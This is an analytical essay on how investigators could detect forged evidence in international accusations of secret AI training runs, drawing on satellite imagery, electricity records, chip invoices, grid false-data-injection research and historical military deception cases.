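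The 5% for misreading is an assumption. Tests of fingerprint examiners on prints of known origin offer a rough comparison. *Review of several false positive error rate estimates for latent fingerprint examination* (Ausdemore, Hendricks and Neumann, 2018) discusses a Miami-Dade police study that reported false matches in about 3% of examinations. Another reading of the evidence allows for as many as 1 in 18. Replacing the 5% with these rates changes the 64% to 75% and 62%, respectively. Governments could run a similar trial by showing analysts images of data centres whose load is on record, without telling them which images are the test.

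Until someone does, a range is more honest than a single figure. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) argues that a likelihood ratio is a personal judgement, so a juror cannot simply plug an expert's ratio into Bayes' rule. It recommends exploring the values that reasonable models could produce. Governments would disagree even more about the starting probability of forgery, which an ally of the accuser might put at 1% and an ally of the accused at 50%. At a 5% error rate, the same mismatch would raise the first estimate to 14% and the second to 94%.

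A second opinion helps a great deal if it is independent. Suppose two teams, each with the same 80% and 5% rates, both find a mismatch. If their mistakes are unrelated, the probability of forgery rises from 64% to about 97%. If the second team uses the same photographs and would misjudge the same condensers in the same way, the probability stays at 64%. Thompson and colleagues describe how this can happen with DNA. In 1993 a jury in Tulsa convicted Timothy Durham of rape after a laboratory mistook a mixture of two people's DNA for a single person's, and a retest might have repeated the error.

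A mismatch also doesn't identify the forger. Suppose the accuser's delivery records conflict with meter readings from the accused state's own grid company. Investigators think it 10% likely that the accuser forged the records and 10% likely that the accused tampered with the meters. Either fraud has an 80% chance of producing a mismatch, and there's a 5% chance of one without fraud. After a mismatch, each government has a 40% chance of being the culprit, and there's a 20% chance that neither cheated. To tell which government is responsible, investigators need evidence that neither controls, such as commercial satellite images of the cooling equipment.

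### Innocent causes

Investigators can make fewer false accusations by checking for common innocent causes before they allege forgery. The simplest is a wrong assumption about the chip type. If an analyst assumed H100s at a site that held B200s with the same total computing power, the predicted load would be too high by a factor of 1.7, which is right at the limit for a cooling estimate.

Sites often run at part of their capacity, or not at all. The monitoring company SynMax flew a drone with a thermal camera over a 50-megawatt data centre building in Vineland, New Jersey, whose reported start date was October 2025. *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* reported that all the cooling units were installed on the roof but cold. At Fairwater, the cooling and backup generators for the first building looked complete in September 2025, but the building didn't go into operation until April 2026.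 An honest analyst could easily have mistakenly dated a training run there to the winter in between.

A channel may also cover only part of a site. Cleanview, which tracks power projects, estimates that xAI's first Memphis data centre has 300 megawatts from the grid and about 200 from its own turbines. At full power, the site would therefore use about 1.7 times what the grid company's meters show, even if every document were genuine.

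A mismatch can arise without forgery, because people announce buildings before they finish them. In January 2026 Elon Musk declared Colossus 2 the first gigawatt-scale training cluster, as Komersant's *Musk’s company is the first in the world* reported. Epoch AI estimated from satellite images that the site had 350 megawatts of cooling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The residual was −1.05, or four standard deviations, so the test would have correctly rejected the claim. The SpaceX filing later implied that the site had only 239 megawatts of IT power that month. But the claim was premature rather than forged, since the site had about 946 megawatts by June. Epoch AI had forecast in 2025 that it would pass one gigawatt in February.

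Plans also go out of date. The regional grid operator, MISO, was planning for Microsoft to add 1,480 megawatts of load at Fairwater in 2026, about three times what the one finished building could draw, including cooling. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected four buildings and 3.3 gigawatts by late 2027. By July 2026 the design had changed to eleven buildings, and Epoch AI expected the last nine in May 2028. A genuine planning document from either year would differ greatly from a meter reading.

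Unit errors produce the largest gaps. The journalist Karen Hao (2025) compared the water that a proposed Google data centre in Chile could use with the amount used by the people of Cerrillos, the district where Google wanted to build it. Her figure for the residents was too low by a factor of 1,000 because it came from a government document that labelled cubic metres as litres. She published a correction in December 2025 after a reader, Andy Masley, questioned the comparison. In the right units, the data centre could use about 5.3 billion litres a year and the residents used 5.1 billion.

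The document was authentic and official, but it contained a mistake that a simple check would have exposed. Taken literally, its figures meant that 88,000 residents each used about 58 litres of water a year, less than a glass a day. The size of a mismatch can also suggest its cause. A ratio close to 1,000 suggests confused units, and a ratio close to 2 suggests that someone confused 8-bit with 16-bit operations, or superchips with single chips. Chinese groups large numbers by ten thousands instead of thousands, so a careless translator is likely to be wrong by a factor of ten. A ratio of 24 may mean that someone read megawatt-hours per day as megawatts.

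A dishonest accuser can offer these explanations too, so each needs its own evidence. If the accuser says a translator dropped a zero, investigators should ask for the original document. If the accuser says half the site was switched off, that half should look cold in thermal images from the same weeks, and the remaining chips must still have been able to finish 10^27 operations in 100 days.

### Forgeries inside the limits

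A generous limit makes false accusations less likely, but it also lets more forgeries pass. According to NIST's *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination*, the chemist Lloyd Currie separated two thresholds in 1968 that laboratories had been confusing. The critical level is the reading above which an analyst may report a detection. The detection limit is the smallest real signal the analyst can reliably report. If the rates of false detections and missed detections are both set at 5%, and the signal can only be positive, the critical level is 1.64 standard deviations and the detection limit is 3.29.

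In the invented case, the signal is the accuser's exaggeration. A residual can be suspicious in either direction, so the test flags any beyond 1.96 standard deviations, the factor of 1.7 from earlier. The exaggeration must be 3.6 standard deviations, or a factor of 2.6, to have a 95% chance of being flagged. The table assumes that the accuser has forged delivery records implying 240 megawatts of IT power, the site's cooling is in proportion to its real load, and investigators have one cooling estimate.

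| Real IT power at the site | Exaggeration | Chance that the estimate crosses the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 200 MW | 1.2 times | 11% |
| 150 MW | 1.6 times | 43% |
| 120 MW | 2 times | 75% |
| 93 MW | 2.6 times | 95% |
| 40 MW | 6 times | almost certain |

An accuser who picked a real 150-megawatt data centre would therefore have a better than even chance of passing the test. Choosing a site with oversized cooling would improve those odds, and fitting the chip count to the site's true power would leave no mismatch. The staff figures are such a loose check that even a 90-fold exaggeration would pass one time in 20.

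Tightening the limit is a poor remedy. At a factor of 1.4, investigators would catch the 150-megawatt forgery 70% of the time instead of 43%, but they would also flag one honest site in five. The likelihood ratio would fall from about 9 to 3.5, making each flag weaker evidence of forgery.

It is better to combine the residuals from several independent channels, including those that pass. Suppose four channels each have a standard deviation of 0.26, and each falls short of what the accusation predicts by a factor of 1.5. No single channel crosses the limit of 1.7, but their average is three standard deviations from zero, which honest errors would produce about once in 500 cases. The IAEA similarly keeps a running total of unaccounted material over successive periods, in which small losses in the same direction accumulate while random errors tend to cancel.

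## Which single-channel forgeries would be exposed first

Suppose the site in the invented accusation is really an ordinary data centre that draws 40 megawatts, and the accuser has forged evidence in only one channel. The forged evidence describes a facility of 290 to 340 megawatts, while every other record describes one about an eighth of that size. Someone will eventually compare them, and how soon depends on who holds the other records, whether they will release them and how large the lie is.

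An analyst may disprove the accusation well before anyone proves the forgery. Whichever document the accuser made up, the analyst can count the cooling units at the site and show within days that the site could not have run 167,000 H100s. The document could still be genuine but describe a different site, and ruling that out usually takes records from its supposed author.

### Satellite images

A forged satellite image is the easiest to expose, because satellites from several countries photograph the same ground and their owners keep the pictures in archives the forger can't alter.

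| Satellites | Finest detail | How often they can look | What they could show at the accused site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet Labs (US) | About 3 m in its daily images | Daily | New halls, dated to within a day or so |
| Vantor (US) | 30 cm | On request | Fans on each cooling unit |
| BlackSky's newest (US) | 35 cm | On request | Rows of cooling units |
| Göktürk-1 (Turkey) | 70 cm | About every two days over Turkey | Halls and vehicles |
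| Foresight radar (UAE) | 25 cm | On request, at night and through cloud | Buildings and large equipment |
| Sentinel-2 (EU) | 10 m | About every five days | Land clearing and halls |
| Landsat-8, thermal (US) | 100 m | Every 16 days | Whether the site as a whole is warm |
| HotSat-2, thermal (UK) | 3.5 m | On request | Which chillers are working |

Planet has more than 200 satellites, which photograph most of the Earth's land once a day, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *Blind Spots* (2026). Its customers can usually see an image a few hours after it is taken (Al-Monitor, 2026). SpaceNews' *Earth observation operators push to deliver satellite images within minutes* describes a demonstration in which an image with 30-centimetre resolution reached Vantor's customer portal in 13 minutes. BlackSky's previous satellites could resolve only about a metre, and Payload reports that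 the company hoped to have a dozen sharper satellites in orbit by the end of 2026.

Commercial images are fairly affordable. The Federation of American Scientists puts them at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre and notes that old images are easier to get than new ones.

On 17 July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine. Four days later, Russia's Defence Ministry showed journalists six satellite images, two of which showed the same part of a Ukrainian air defence base near Donetsk. A Buk missile launcher appeared in the image dated 14 July but not in the one dated 17 July, which suggested that Ukraine had moved it in time to shoot down the plane.

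In *Comparison of Digital Globe 17 July Satellite Imagery* (2015), Bellingcat, a group that investigates conflicts using public sources, compared the Russian pictures with one that the American company DigitalGlobe had taken of the base on 17 July. The times printed on the images were at most 36 minutes apart. DigitalGlobe's image showed the launcher still in its usual place. The positions of other vehicles, the vegetation, the worn patches of grass and the plough marks in a nearby field also differed from those in the Russian images.

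Bellingcat used dated Google Earth images to work out when the Russian pictures were taken. The base did not match the pictures on 2 July or 21 July. A gap in the vegetation in the Russian image was absent on 30 May and present on 19 June. The pictures therefore date from between 30 May and 2 July, and Bellingcat settled on early June. Whoever prepared them had overlooked the vegetation while attending to the launcher.

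An earlier report, Bellingcat's *Forensic Analysis of Satellite Images Released by the Russian Ministry of Defense* (2015), relied partly on the image files themselves. It found traces of Photoshop and areas with different levels of compression, and concluded that somebody had probably added a cloud. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert, later examined the images with different software, and Bellingcat's founder said the images had been heavily edited, according to an account republished by KHPG, a Ukrainian human rights group. This kind of evidence is easier to dispute than a comparison with dated images, which needs no judgement about editing software. Adding a caption in Photoshop also leaves traces, and Bellingcat attributed three of the five odd areas in one picture to labels and brightness changes.

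Exposing the forgery took a long time, though. Ukraine's security service called the images fake by 30 July 2014, but Ukraine was a party to the dispute, and Russia published a rebuttal two days later. The DigitalGlobe image was already four days old when the ministry held its press conference, yet nobody used it in public for almost 11 months. Bellingcat bought it only in 2015, with donations from readers, and published its comparison that June. Before then, a group of Russian military engineers had used the ministry's images to estimate where the missile came from, in a report published by the newspaper *Novaya Gazeta*.

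Two details from the MH17 dispute would be useful in the invented case. The ministry had insisted that the locations and times of its images were accurate, so nobody could later blame a labelling mistake. Before revealing their findings, investigators should ask an accuser to confirm the place and date of every image. Bellingcat also published the catalogue number of the image it bought. Google Earth later added that image to its public archive, as the Kyiv Post reported, so anyone could check the comparison for free.

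Forging a satellite image has since become much easier. In March 2026 the *Tehran Times*, an Iranian state-aligned newspaper, posted a picture that appeared to show American radar equipment destroyed at a base in Qatar. Researchers found that the picture was an AI-altered Google Earth image of a different American base, in Bahrain, according to an AFP report in the Taipei Times. Cars were parked in the same spaces in both images. Deepfake Watch's *Can we trust Google Earth as evidence anymore?* dates the original to 10 February 2025 and reports that the fake had 950,000 views before a fact-check appeared. AFP put the eventual total in the millions. Vantor exposed another set of fakes, which showed a fire at the airport in Niamey, Niger, by checking its own images of the terminal.

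Investigators caught some of the Iran war fakes through mistakes that forgers will learn to avoid. One had gibberish for coordinates, and AFP found an invisible watermark that Google's image software adds. But tools that look for such marks can miss them. This summer Google added a feature to Google Earth that altered real images of any place on request, then withdrew it within 48 hours. The Dutch researcher Henk van Ess ran some of the results through Google's checking tool, which found no watermark. A commercial detector rated one of them 1% likely to be AI-generated video. A forged image of the accused site might therefore look flawless but still not match archived images. Critics should order their comparison image from the company that took it, because a screenshot of Google Earth could now be fake.

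In the invented case, the forger would have to add halls for the chips and either ten or more cooling towers or a couple of hundred chillers. Even if the halls covered only 33,000 square metres, the minimum implied by Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, they would fill more than 300 Sentinel-2 pixels, so investigators could check for them with the free images. A forger who added a single cooling tower to the real site would exaggerate its capacity by about 30 megawatts. The tower would be too small to see in a Sentinel-2 image, so investigators would need an image with 30-centimetre resolution to check for it.

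### Thermal images

A forged thermal image is harder to refute, because heat output changes from hour to hour and few thermal cameras cover any one site. A genuine image taken two days later doesn't show how the chillers were running on the forged image's date. Landsat-8 would pass over the site about six times in 100 days, and clouds would spoil some of those passes. HotSat-2 takes images where its customers request them, so its archive might have none of the site.

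If a forged thermal image shows warm chillers where there are none, a sharp daylight picture from any month of the run refutes it. A more careful forger would take a real thermal image and make the equipment in it look hotter. At a site with cooling for 40 megawatts this would achieve very little, since the equipment could not remove the heat from 167,000 H100s however hot it looked. It would work better at a site with far more cooling than it uses, like Google's in Omaha, where investigators could expose the forgery only with another thermal image from about the same time or with the site's electricity records.

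### Electricity records

A forged electricity record might be a bill, a page of meter readings or a letter from the grid company that puts the site's load at 300 megawatts. The grid company could refute it most precisely. It meters large customers around the clock and keeps the readings for billing, so it could produce the true load for all 100 days almost immediately. If the forgery is a bill with an invoice number, the company could look up what it actually sent under that number. Billing meters are accurate to about 1%, so even a modest exaggeration would show.

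But the company operates in the accused state, and the accuser would say the company had doctored the readings. Outsiders would therefore start by counting the cooling units they can see. The count would take a few days and would almost certainly expose an exaggeration from 40 to 300 megawatts. An exaggeration from 40 to 60 megawatts would probably pass, because investigators have to allow for a cooling estimate being off by a factor of 1.7.

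The substation gives a second estimate. In July 2024 the public utility in Memphis published a satellite image of xAI's site, labeling one substation as 8 megawatts and a planned one as 150. The Federation of American Scientists noticed a third substation about the same size as the planned one and inferred that it could also supply about 150 megawatts. A May 2025 statement from the utility supported this inference, saying that xAI was receiving 150 megawatts and would get another 150 it had requested through a new substation. The estimate worked because there was a substation of known capacity nearby, which investigators might not have at the accused site.

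In the United States, air quality permits usually list a data centre's backup generators and their capacity. Epoch AI uses the total as a guide to peak load, because operators often install enough generators to run the whole site. If a forged electricity bill showed 300 megawatts and the permit listed 45 megawatts of generators, the accuser would have to explain the gap, although the largest AI sites increasingly install less backup than the whole site needs. Many other countries don't publish such permits.

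Investigators who can't rely on the grid company may try to measure the load themselves. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, review ten ways to detect secret training and secret data centres. For electricity, they suggest obtaining grid data through espionage or using devices that measure activity on the grid. They also warn that a state could hide a data centre's consumption by building it inside a power plant. An accuser could use this warning to explain why a site has no large grid connection, but only if the site is next to a power plant that can generate 340 megawatts.

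### Invoices for chips and switches

An invoice for 167,000 H100s implies almost 21,000 servers, a payment of about $6 billion, a delivery route and a seller. The natural check is to compare the invoice with the seller's own records. If the invoice lists serial numbers, which a careful forger would leave out, the manufacturer can look up where each server went, and finding that a few went to a customer in another country would be enough to discredit the document.

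If the United States were the accuser, Nvidia would be answering questions about its own government's charge. People outside the United States would probably give more weight to Nvidia's answer if it denied selling the chips than if it confirmed the sale.

Customs records are the next check, and they can be quick. Bloomberg's count of Megaspeed's imports into Malaysia and Indonesia ran to November 2025 and was in the news by the end of December, a delay of about a month. Supplier records can be much slower. The Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, and 18 months later no government had published a full account of the chips. Payments would probably take as long to check, because investigators would need help from banks in several countries. Wasil and colleagues suggest requiring banks to flag unusual purchases of AI hardware, but note that buyers can hide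 behind shell companies.

An accuser can also say that the chips were smuggled, which would explain a missing customs record. The invoice can still be checked against the physical site. A forged invoice for up to about 39,000 H100s, or 1.7 times what a 40-megawatt site can power, might be consistent with the site's cooling. But a cluster of that size would need about 14 months to perform 10^27 operations at the assumed utilisation, so the accuser would have to give up either the invoice or the claim that training took 100 days.

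An order for network switches is a looser check. The designs described earlier need between 12 and 109 switches for every 1,000 accelerators, so an order for 6,500 switches could fit anywhere from 60,000 to 540,000 accelerators. A 40-megawatt site could power at most about 23,000 H100s, which would need no more than 2,500 switches even in the design that uses the most. The forged order would be at least 2.6 times too large. The accuser could reply that the operator was buying ahead for a bigger site, and only the switch manufacturer could show that it never received the order. Because the order doesn't depend on anything visible from outside, the forgery could go unexposed for months.

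A wrong date can expose a forgery of either document much sooner. If an order lists a model that was not yet on sale at the order's date, the manufacturer's product announcement is enough to refute it.

### Staff lists and witnesses

A forged headcount could go undetected indefinitely, while a forged list of names gives investigators people to trace. Although the accused state holds their tax records, a journalist could contact some of them or their previous employers within days. One wrong name could be a clerical error, but if ten people on a list of 80 were working elsewhere or never existed, the list has no value as evidence.

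False insider testimony can fall anywhere in the ranking, depending on what it describes. A photograph could disprove a claim that there are two hundred chillers behind the main hall, and Sentinel-2 images could disprove a claim that construction crews finished in March. False statements about what the computers were doing are much safer for the witness, because only other insiders could contradict them.

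Anonymity protects a false witness as well as a real one. Investigators could ask a trusted third party to check the witness's identity and employment without publishing either, and the check would take weeks. If the accuser refuses the check, the testimony may be impossible to refute.

### When the holder won't release the record

Archived images are useful only if their owners release them, and in 2026 American companies stopped doing so for much of the Middle East. The United States and Israel began their air campaign against Iran at the end of February. On 6 March Planet began delaying the release of new images of the Gulf by four days. On 11 March it lengthened the delay to 14 days and expanded the area to include all of Iran. On 4 April it said it would withhold images of the region indefinitely because the US government had asked all imagery providers to do so, as Shakil (2026) reported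 for Reuters. Planet said it had imposed the earlier delays because adversaries might use its images to target American and allied forces. Vantor also restricted access, but says the government never asked it to.

Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that independent images matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, when people still dispute what happened. An accusation of secret training might move more slowly, but governments could decide on sanctions, or something worse, within a week. If Washington made the accusation and an American company held the only recent high-resolution images of the site, even the original four-day delay would cover the most important part of the dispute.

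American law lets the government order such restrictions through satellite companies' licences, a power known as shutter control. The government has never formally used this power and may not need to, because it is the companies' largest customer, as the analyst Ollie Ballinger pointed out in a *New York Times* essay summarised in Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026).

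SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported on 5 July that Planet was restoring access to the withheld images, and the Russian-language *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (Kener, 2026) reported that it had reopened about 250,000 images taken since 9 March. A forged image of an Iranian site from mid-March could thus have gone unchecked against Planet's archive for almost four months, but not permanently. American attacks resumed on 7 July, and by late November Planet had restored access only in part, according to Militarnyi.

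European images were much harder to suppress. On 26 May American officials asked the EU to delay its Sentinel images of the region, according to Al Arabiya's *EU grants us request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026). The EU agreed seven weeks later, but only to a 24-hour delay for images of part of the Gulf of Oman (Council of the EU, 2026). A fire at a Dutch data centre on 7 May interrupted the service more, stopping the production of images from two of the Sentinel-2 satellites. ESA said it would publish the missing images later, in *Copernicus Sentinel-2A and Sentinel-2C Data Production Interruption on 7 May 2026* (2026).

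Other suppliers replaced some of the missing imagery. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that Chinese companies and other competitors soon offered pictures of the places that American firms had stopped showing. Airbus, a European company, was selling high-resolution images for a few hundred dollars each. Some countries now have their own satellites, but these often depend on foreign help, as Kelevitch (2026) points out in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*. The UAE, for example, decides where its Foresight satellites point, but it made them with a Finnish company.

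Images from one side of a conflict can also be useful if they can be checked against a neutral archive. In May the *Washington Post* used 128 satellite images published by Iranian state-affiliated media to count the damage to American bases. Its reporters checked 109 of them against Sentinel-2 images and also used older high-resolution pictures from Planet. The Iranian images passed these checks, and the *Post* counted 228 damaged structures and pieces of equipment at 15 sites, far more than the US government had acknowledged. One of the reporters said that recent Planet images would have given the team full confidence. An accused state could likewise publish sharp pictures from its own satellites and invite outsiders to compare them with Sentinel-2. At 10 metres a pixel, outsiders could confirm the halls and the season but not the number of fans.

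The accused state may have the best rebuttal and still refuse to release it. Meter readings and a chip register could clear it of the alleged training run, but they might also reveal smuggled chips, a military project or the true size of its AI industry. The United States was in a comparable position in the Gulf. It knew better than anyone what Iran had hit, but did not publish the full extent of the damage. The undisclosed facts supported Iran's claims, but a government with an innocent reason for secrecy might have done the same. If innocent and guilty states refuse about equally often, a refusal hardly changes the odds that the accusation is true.

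A narrower disclosure might be acceptable to both sides. The accused could let engineers from a neutral country inspect the meter and its records and report only whether the site's load ever exceeded 100 megawatts during the 100 days. A "no" would refute the accusation without revealing the actual load. The accuser might still claim that the site had a hidden power supply, but investigators could look for one using overhead imagery.

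### Current runs, past runs and runs without a place

If the alleged run is still going on, investigators can order sharp images for the next clear day, request thermal images for the same week and press for a visit. A forged satellite image would then be exposed first. Forged electricity records and chip invoices would be next, because a count of the cooling units would contradict them.

If the run ended a year or two ago, nobody can now take a thermal image of it, and HotSat-2 has only been in orbit since March 2026, so a forged thermal image drops towards the bottom of the ranking. Daylight images remain almost as useful, because halls and cooling towers rarely vanish, and pictures from before and after the alleged run can show what stood there in between. The Federation of American Scientists used such images to check a data centre in Ajman, in the UAE. Its developer announced on 21 April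 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed that parts of the foundations were still missing, and the steel seemed to be nearing completion only in August. The developer may have meant something else by "steel structures", but anyone with Google Earth could have questioned the announcement.

With time, customs figures, annual accounts and tax returns for the period will be complete, and witnesses may have left the country or changed jobs. But people forget details, and companies eventually delete old records.

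Most forgeries are harder to expose when the accusation doesn't name a place. A bill with no address can't be compared with any building, and neither can most testimony. Chip invoices and staff lists can still be checked against the sellers and people they name. A satellite image remains the riskiest thing to forge because it shows a place even if the accuser doesn't name one. Researchers traced the supposed Qatari base to Bahrain this way. Epoch AI has found data centres from little more than a county name by searching satellite images for freshly cleared land and comparing the buildings with ones it already knew.

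Investigators could also search the whole accused country for a 340-megawatt site, which would be hard to overlook. That might take months, and finding nothing would not end the dispute, since the accuser could say that the run used many small sites.

The times in the table estimate how soon somebody could contradict the forged evidence, based on the cases above. Where an accusation names a place, the estimates assume that a real 40-megawatt site exists there. The numbers in brackets show the order of exposure.

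| Forged evidence | Smallest lie likely to show | Current run, named site | Past run, named site | No place given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite image | One cooling tower in a 30 cm image, a whole hall in a 10 m image | Hours to days (1) | Days (1) | Days to weeks (1) |
| Electricity record | More than 1.7 times the real load against a cooling count, a few per cent against the real meters | Days (2) | Days (2) | Perhaps never (6) |
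| Chip invoices | More than 1.7 times what the site can power, or a few wrong serial numbers | Days, but months for the seller's books (3) | Days to weeks (3) | Months (3) |
| Thermal image | One chiller that doesn't exist | Days to weeks (4) | Months, perhaps never (6) | Months, perhaps never (5) |
| Staff list with names | Several people who were elsewhere | Weeks (5) | Weeks to months (4) | Weeks to months (2) |
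| Network orders | Several times what the site's chips could need | Months (6) | Months (5) | Months (4) |
| Anonymous testimony | Any detail visible from above | Perhaps never (7) | Perhaps never (7) | Perhaps never (7) |

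## Forgeries that pass the test

A careful accuser would avoid forgeries that an archived photograph can expose within days. It could accuse a real data centre that does lawful work, forge evidence from several sources so that it agrees, or allege a training run too small or too scattered to stand out. It could also claim that the accused state hid the site underground or under water. Any of these false accusations can survive a comparison of chips, power and heat, so investigators need other evidence and need to know how strongly a passed test supports an accusation.

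### A real data centre with a false use

Suppose the named site really is a commercial data centre with 167,000 H100s, and its chips spent the 100 days running a finished model for paying customers. The delivery records are genuine, the cooling equipment matches the load, and technicians confirm what was in the racks. The accuser needs to forge only one piece of evidence, such as a memo describing a secret training run. Every residual is close to zero because the accuser has described the site correctly except for its use.

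Investigators can conclude that the site could have performed the run. But any other lawful data centre of that size could have too, so the match is equally likely whether the charge is true or false. The match therefore doesn't change the odds that the charge is true, and the case still depends entirely on the memo.

The pattern of electricity use might help to separate training from serving customers. Training chips work in step and pause together, while the load from customers tends to rise and fall with the time of day. But Scher and Thiergart expect that it would be hard to classify a chip's work from its power use if a well-resourced state were trying to mislead the observer. They think it might work if the operator briefly gave its code to inspectors, who could then record the power use of each kind of work on that hardware.

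The register of chip activity that Scher and Thiergart propose would be stronger evidence. A run of 10^27 operations would take 140 million of the site's 400 million chip-hours even if the chips ran at top speed throughout, which no real run achieves. The accused state could therefore refute the charge by showing that more than 260 million chip-hours, or 65% of the total, went to customers, however skilled its engineers are.

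To check the register, inspectors could pick a sample of the recorded jobs, run parts of them again in a data centre that both governments trust, and compare the results. Scher and Thiergart call such a trusted facility a tall order. Baker and colleagues describe equipment that could support the same check while the chips are working:

- security features inside the chips that log what they do
- taps on the network cables, which copy the data that chips exchange
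- sensors that measure power use, to test whether the declared jobs add up to everything the site did

Baker and colleagues think each of these could eventually be enough on its own, but until the technology matures, a determined state could probably get round any one of them. In a dispute this year, the accused state would have to rely on ordinary business records. The most useful would be the bills and logs kept by customers abroad, which the accused government can't rewrite.

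A state that expects such accusations could set up its data centres to make the accusations less believable. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links outside it. The slow links can carry text to customers but not the adjustments that chips exchange in conventional training. The invented site would have about 1,300 such groups. Training methods that need less communication, such as DiLoCo, weaken this safeguard.

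All this evidence is much stronger against a claim of 10^27 operations than against a smaller one. The strictest of the treaty proposals bans training runs above 10^24 operations, which the whole site could perform in about 50 minutes at top speed, or in less than two and a half hours at 35% utilisation. To rule out such a run, the register would have to account for more than 99.9% of the chip-hours. An accuser whose original claim has failed might therefore fall back on a smaller one, which the accused could hardly disprove, although a memo about 10^27 operations would be no evidence for it.

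### Several channels forged together

Electrical engineers have studied a close relative of coordinated forgery. A grid's control centre estimates the state of the grid from meter readings, then calculates what each meter should have shown if the estimate were right. If the real readings are too far from the calculated ones, the software raises an alarm. In symbols:

- readings: z = Hx + e
- residual: ‖z − Hx̂‖

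Here x is the true state of the grid, H is the matrix that converts a state into the readings it should produce, e is the meters' ordinary error, and x̂ is the estimated state. This residual is an overall difference rather than the logarithm of a ratio, but it serves the same purpose as the residual investigators would use for a data centre.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that false readings can leave the residual exactly as it was. If an attacker adds Hc to the readings, where c is any change in the state, the estimate also moves by c, and the two changes cancel:

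- ‖(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c)‖ = ‖z − Hx̂‖

Suppose a data centre's only unknown is its IT power, which is really 40 megawatts, and the whole facility uses 1.3 times as much. Three perfectly accurate records would then show 40 megawatts for the chips and their servers, 52 for the grid meter and 52 for the heat. If a forger changes only the meter reading, to 312, no single load fits all three records. The best fit is 117 megawatts of IT power, which misses the records by 77, 160 and 100 megawatts. If the forger changes all three, to 240, 312 and 312, they fit a load of 240 megawatts exactly. A check for consistency alone can't distinguish this set from a genuine one.

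Redundancy exposes a single false reading. If the grid meter were the only record, any number on it would fit some load and leave no residual. Liu and colleagues also proved that an attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always succeed, where m is the number of meters and n the number of unknowns. With three records and one unknown, that means controlling all three, and each further record of the site's size adds one to the number the forger must control.

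Forging readings from a real grid is easier than this example suggests. In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker usually needed to control only ten to falsify one chosen quantity, because each meter's reading depends on a few nearby parts of the network. By contrast, a data centre's size affects its power use, heat and hardware purchases, so a forger who misstates it has to falsify records of all three. But the forged records don't have to match perfectly. Liu and colleagues showed that attackers can do more damage by also exploiting the small errors that the software tolerates, and an accuser could exploit the allowance for uncertain cooling estimates in the same way.

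Earlier work assumed a simplified, linear model of the grid. In *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, Xiao and Weng (2026) show that the same limit applies to the full nonlinear equations, and that an attacker can exploit it without a detailed model of the particular grid. They conclude that operators need other defences besides consistency tests.

Liu and colleagues point out that the attacker must still know the grid's current layout, which changes with every repair and breakdown, and tamper with meters that are often inside guarded substations. Experienced operators might also notice something odd. An accuser who forges evidence about a foreign data centre would similarly need to know the site's outages and repairs during the 100 days and change records that other people hold.

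*Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* shows that detecting these attacks requires only protecting a set of basic measurements, meaning a set large enough to determine the state of the grid without the others, and that this protection is both necessary and sufficient. For a site whose only unknown is its size, protecting one record would be enough in principle. If the forger in the example can't change the 52 on the grid meter, the other two records must agree with 52 or the forgery can be detected.

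In practice, the record would have to be one that neither government could tamper with. That excludes the grid company's meter readings, and also the chip manufacturer's books if the manufacturer is in the accuser's own country. Satellite archives, customs files from a country the chips passed through, and the records of the seller's bank are better candidates.

If the real site drew 40 megawatts, a dated image of its cooling equipment would be enough to show that the whole set of papers was forged. A coordinated forgery therefore has a good chance of passing only if the accuser ties it to a real site of about the right size or to a place nobody can photograph.

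### What older deceptions suggest

Military planners reached similar conclusions long before anyone attacked a power grid with false data. R. V. Jones, a physicist in British scientific intelligence during the Second World War, held that a fake becomes harder to sustain as the enemy gains more ways of observing it. Barton Whaley, an American scholar of deception, argued that a fake always differs somehow from the real thing, so the defender has to find the difference.

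The US Army's *FM 90-2 Chapter 1*, a manual on battlefield deception, includes Jones's idea among its ten maxims, with the qualification that, within limits, the enemy is more likely to believe the story when the deceiver controls more channels. A dossier with five matching documents is therefore more persuasive than one with a single document, even if the same office forged all five.

The manual describes a German deception that failed because of the kind of mismatch a physical check looks for. In 1941 Germany pretended to prepare an invasion of south-east England to disguise its preparations for attacking the Soviet Union. The story called for eight infantry divisions, and the Germans held conspicuous exercises and gave soldiers swimming lessons. But they had only five landing barges and ten fishing boats to carry the assault force, which made the activity unbelievable, according to the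 manual.

In 110 of the 131 cases in the manual's historical data (84%), the deception matched what the enemy already believed, and surprise was more likely in those cases than in the others. An accuser would therefore do best to accuse a state that its audience already suspects. Investigators who think the charge is probably true before they see the evidence will be tempted to treat a loose match as confirmation, so before they look at the site, they should decide how large a mismatch they will accept.

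People also tend to trust conclusions they have worked out for themselves. During the North African campaign, the British printed a false map of the area near Alam el Halfa and let the Germans capture it in an armoured car. The map showed rough ground on the route the British wanted the Germans to avoid, and the Germans took the other route. The manual says that successful deceptions often make the target work for the evidence or for its meaning. If an accuser leaked only a list of chips, analysts might calculate the power themselves, find a real site with that load and feel they had confirmed the list, when they had shown only that it fits a site the accuser could also have found.

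But rejecting every convenient document would be a mistake. Early in the Second World War, a German aircraft made a forced landing in Belgium, carrying officers who had the plans for the attack on Holland and Belgium. They tried to burn the plans and failed. The papers were genuine, but the Belgians decided they must be a trick because they thought the Germans could not be so careless.

Investigators can also check whether the evidence agrees too well. Honest, independent estimates of a site's power differ. If four such estimates each have the standard deviation of 0.26 used earlier, all four would fall within 5% of one another in only about one case in 1,200. Agreement that close suggests a common source, though it may be an innocent one, such as a company announcement that all four analysts had read.

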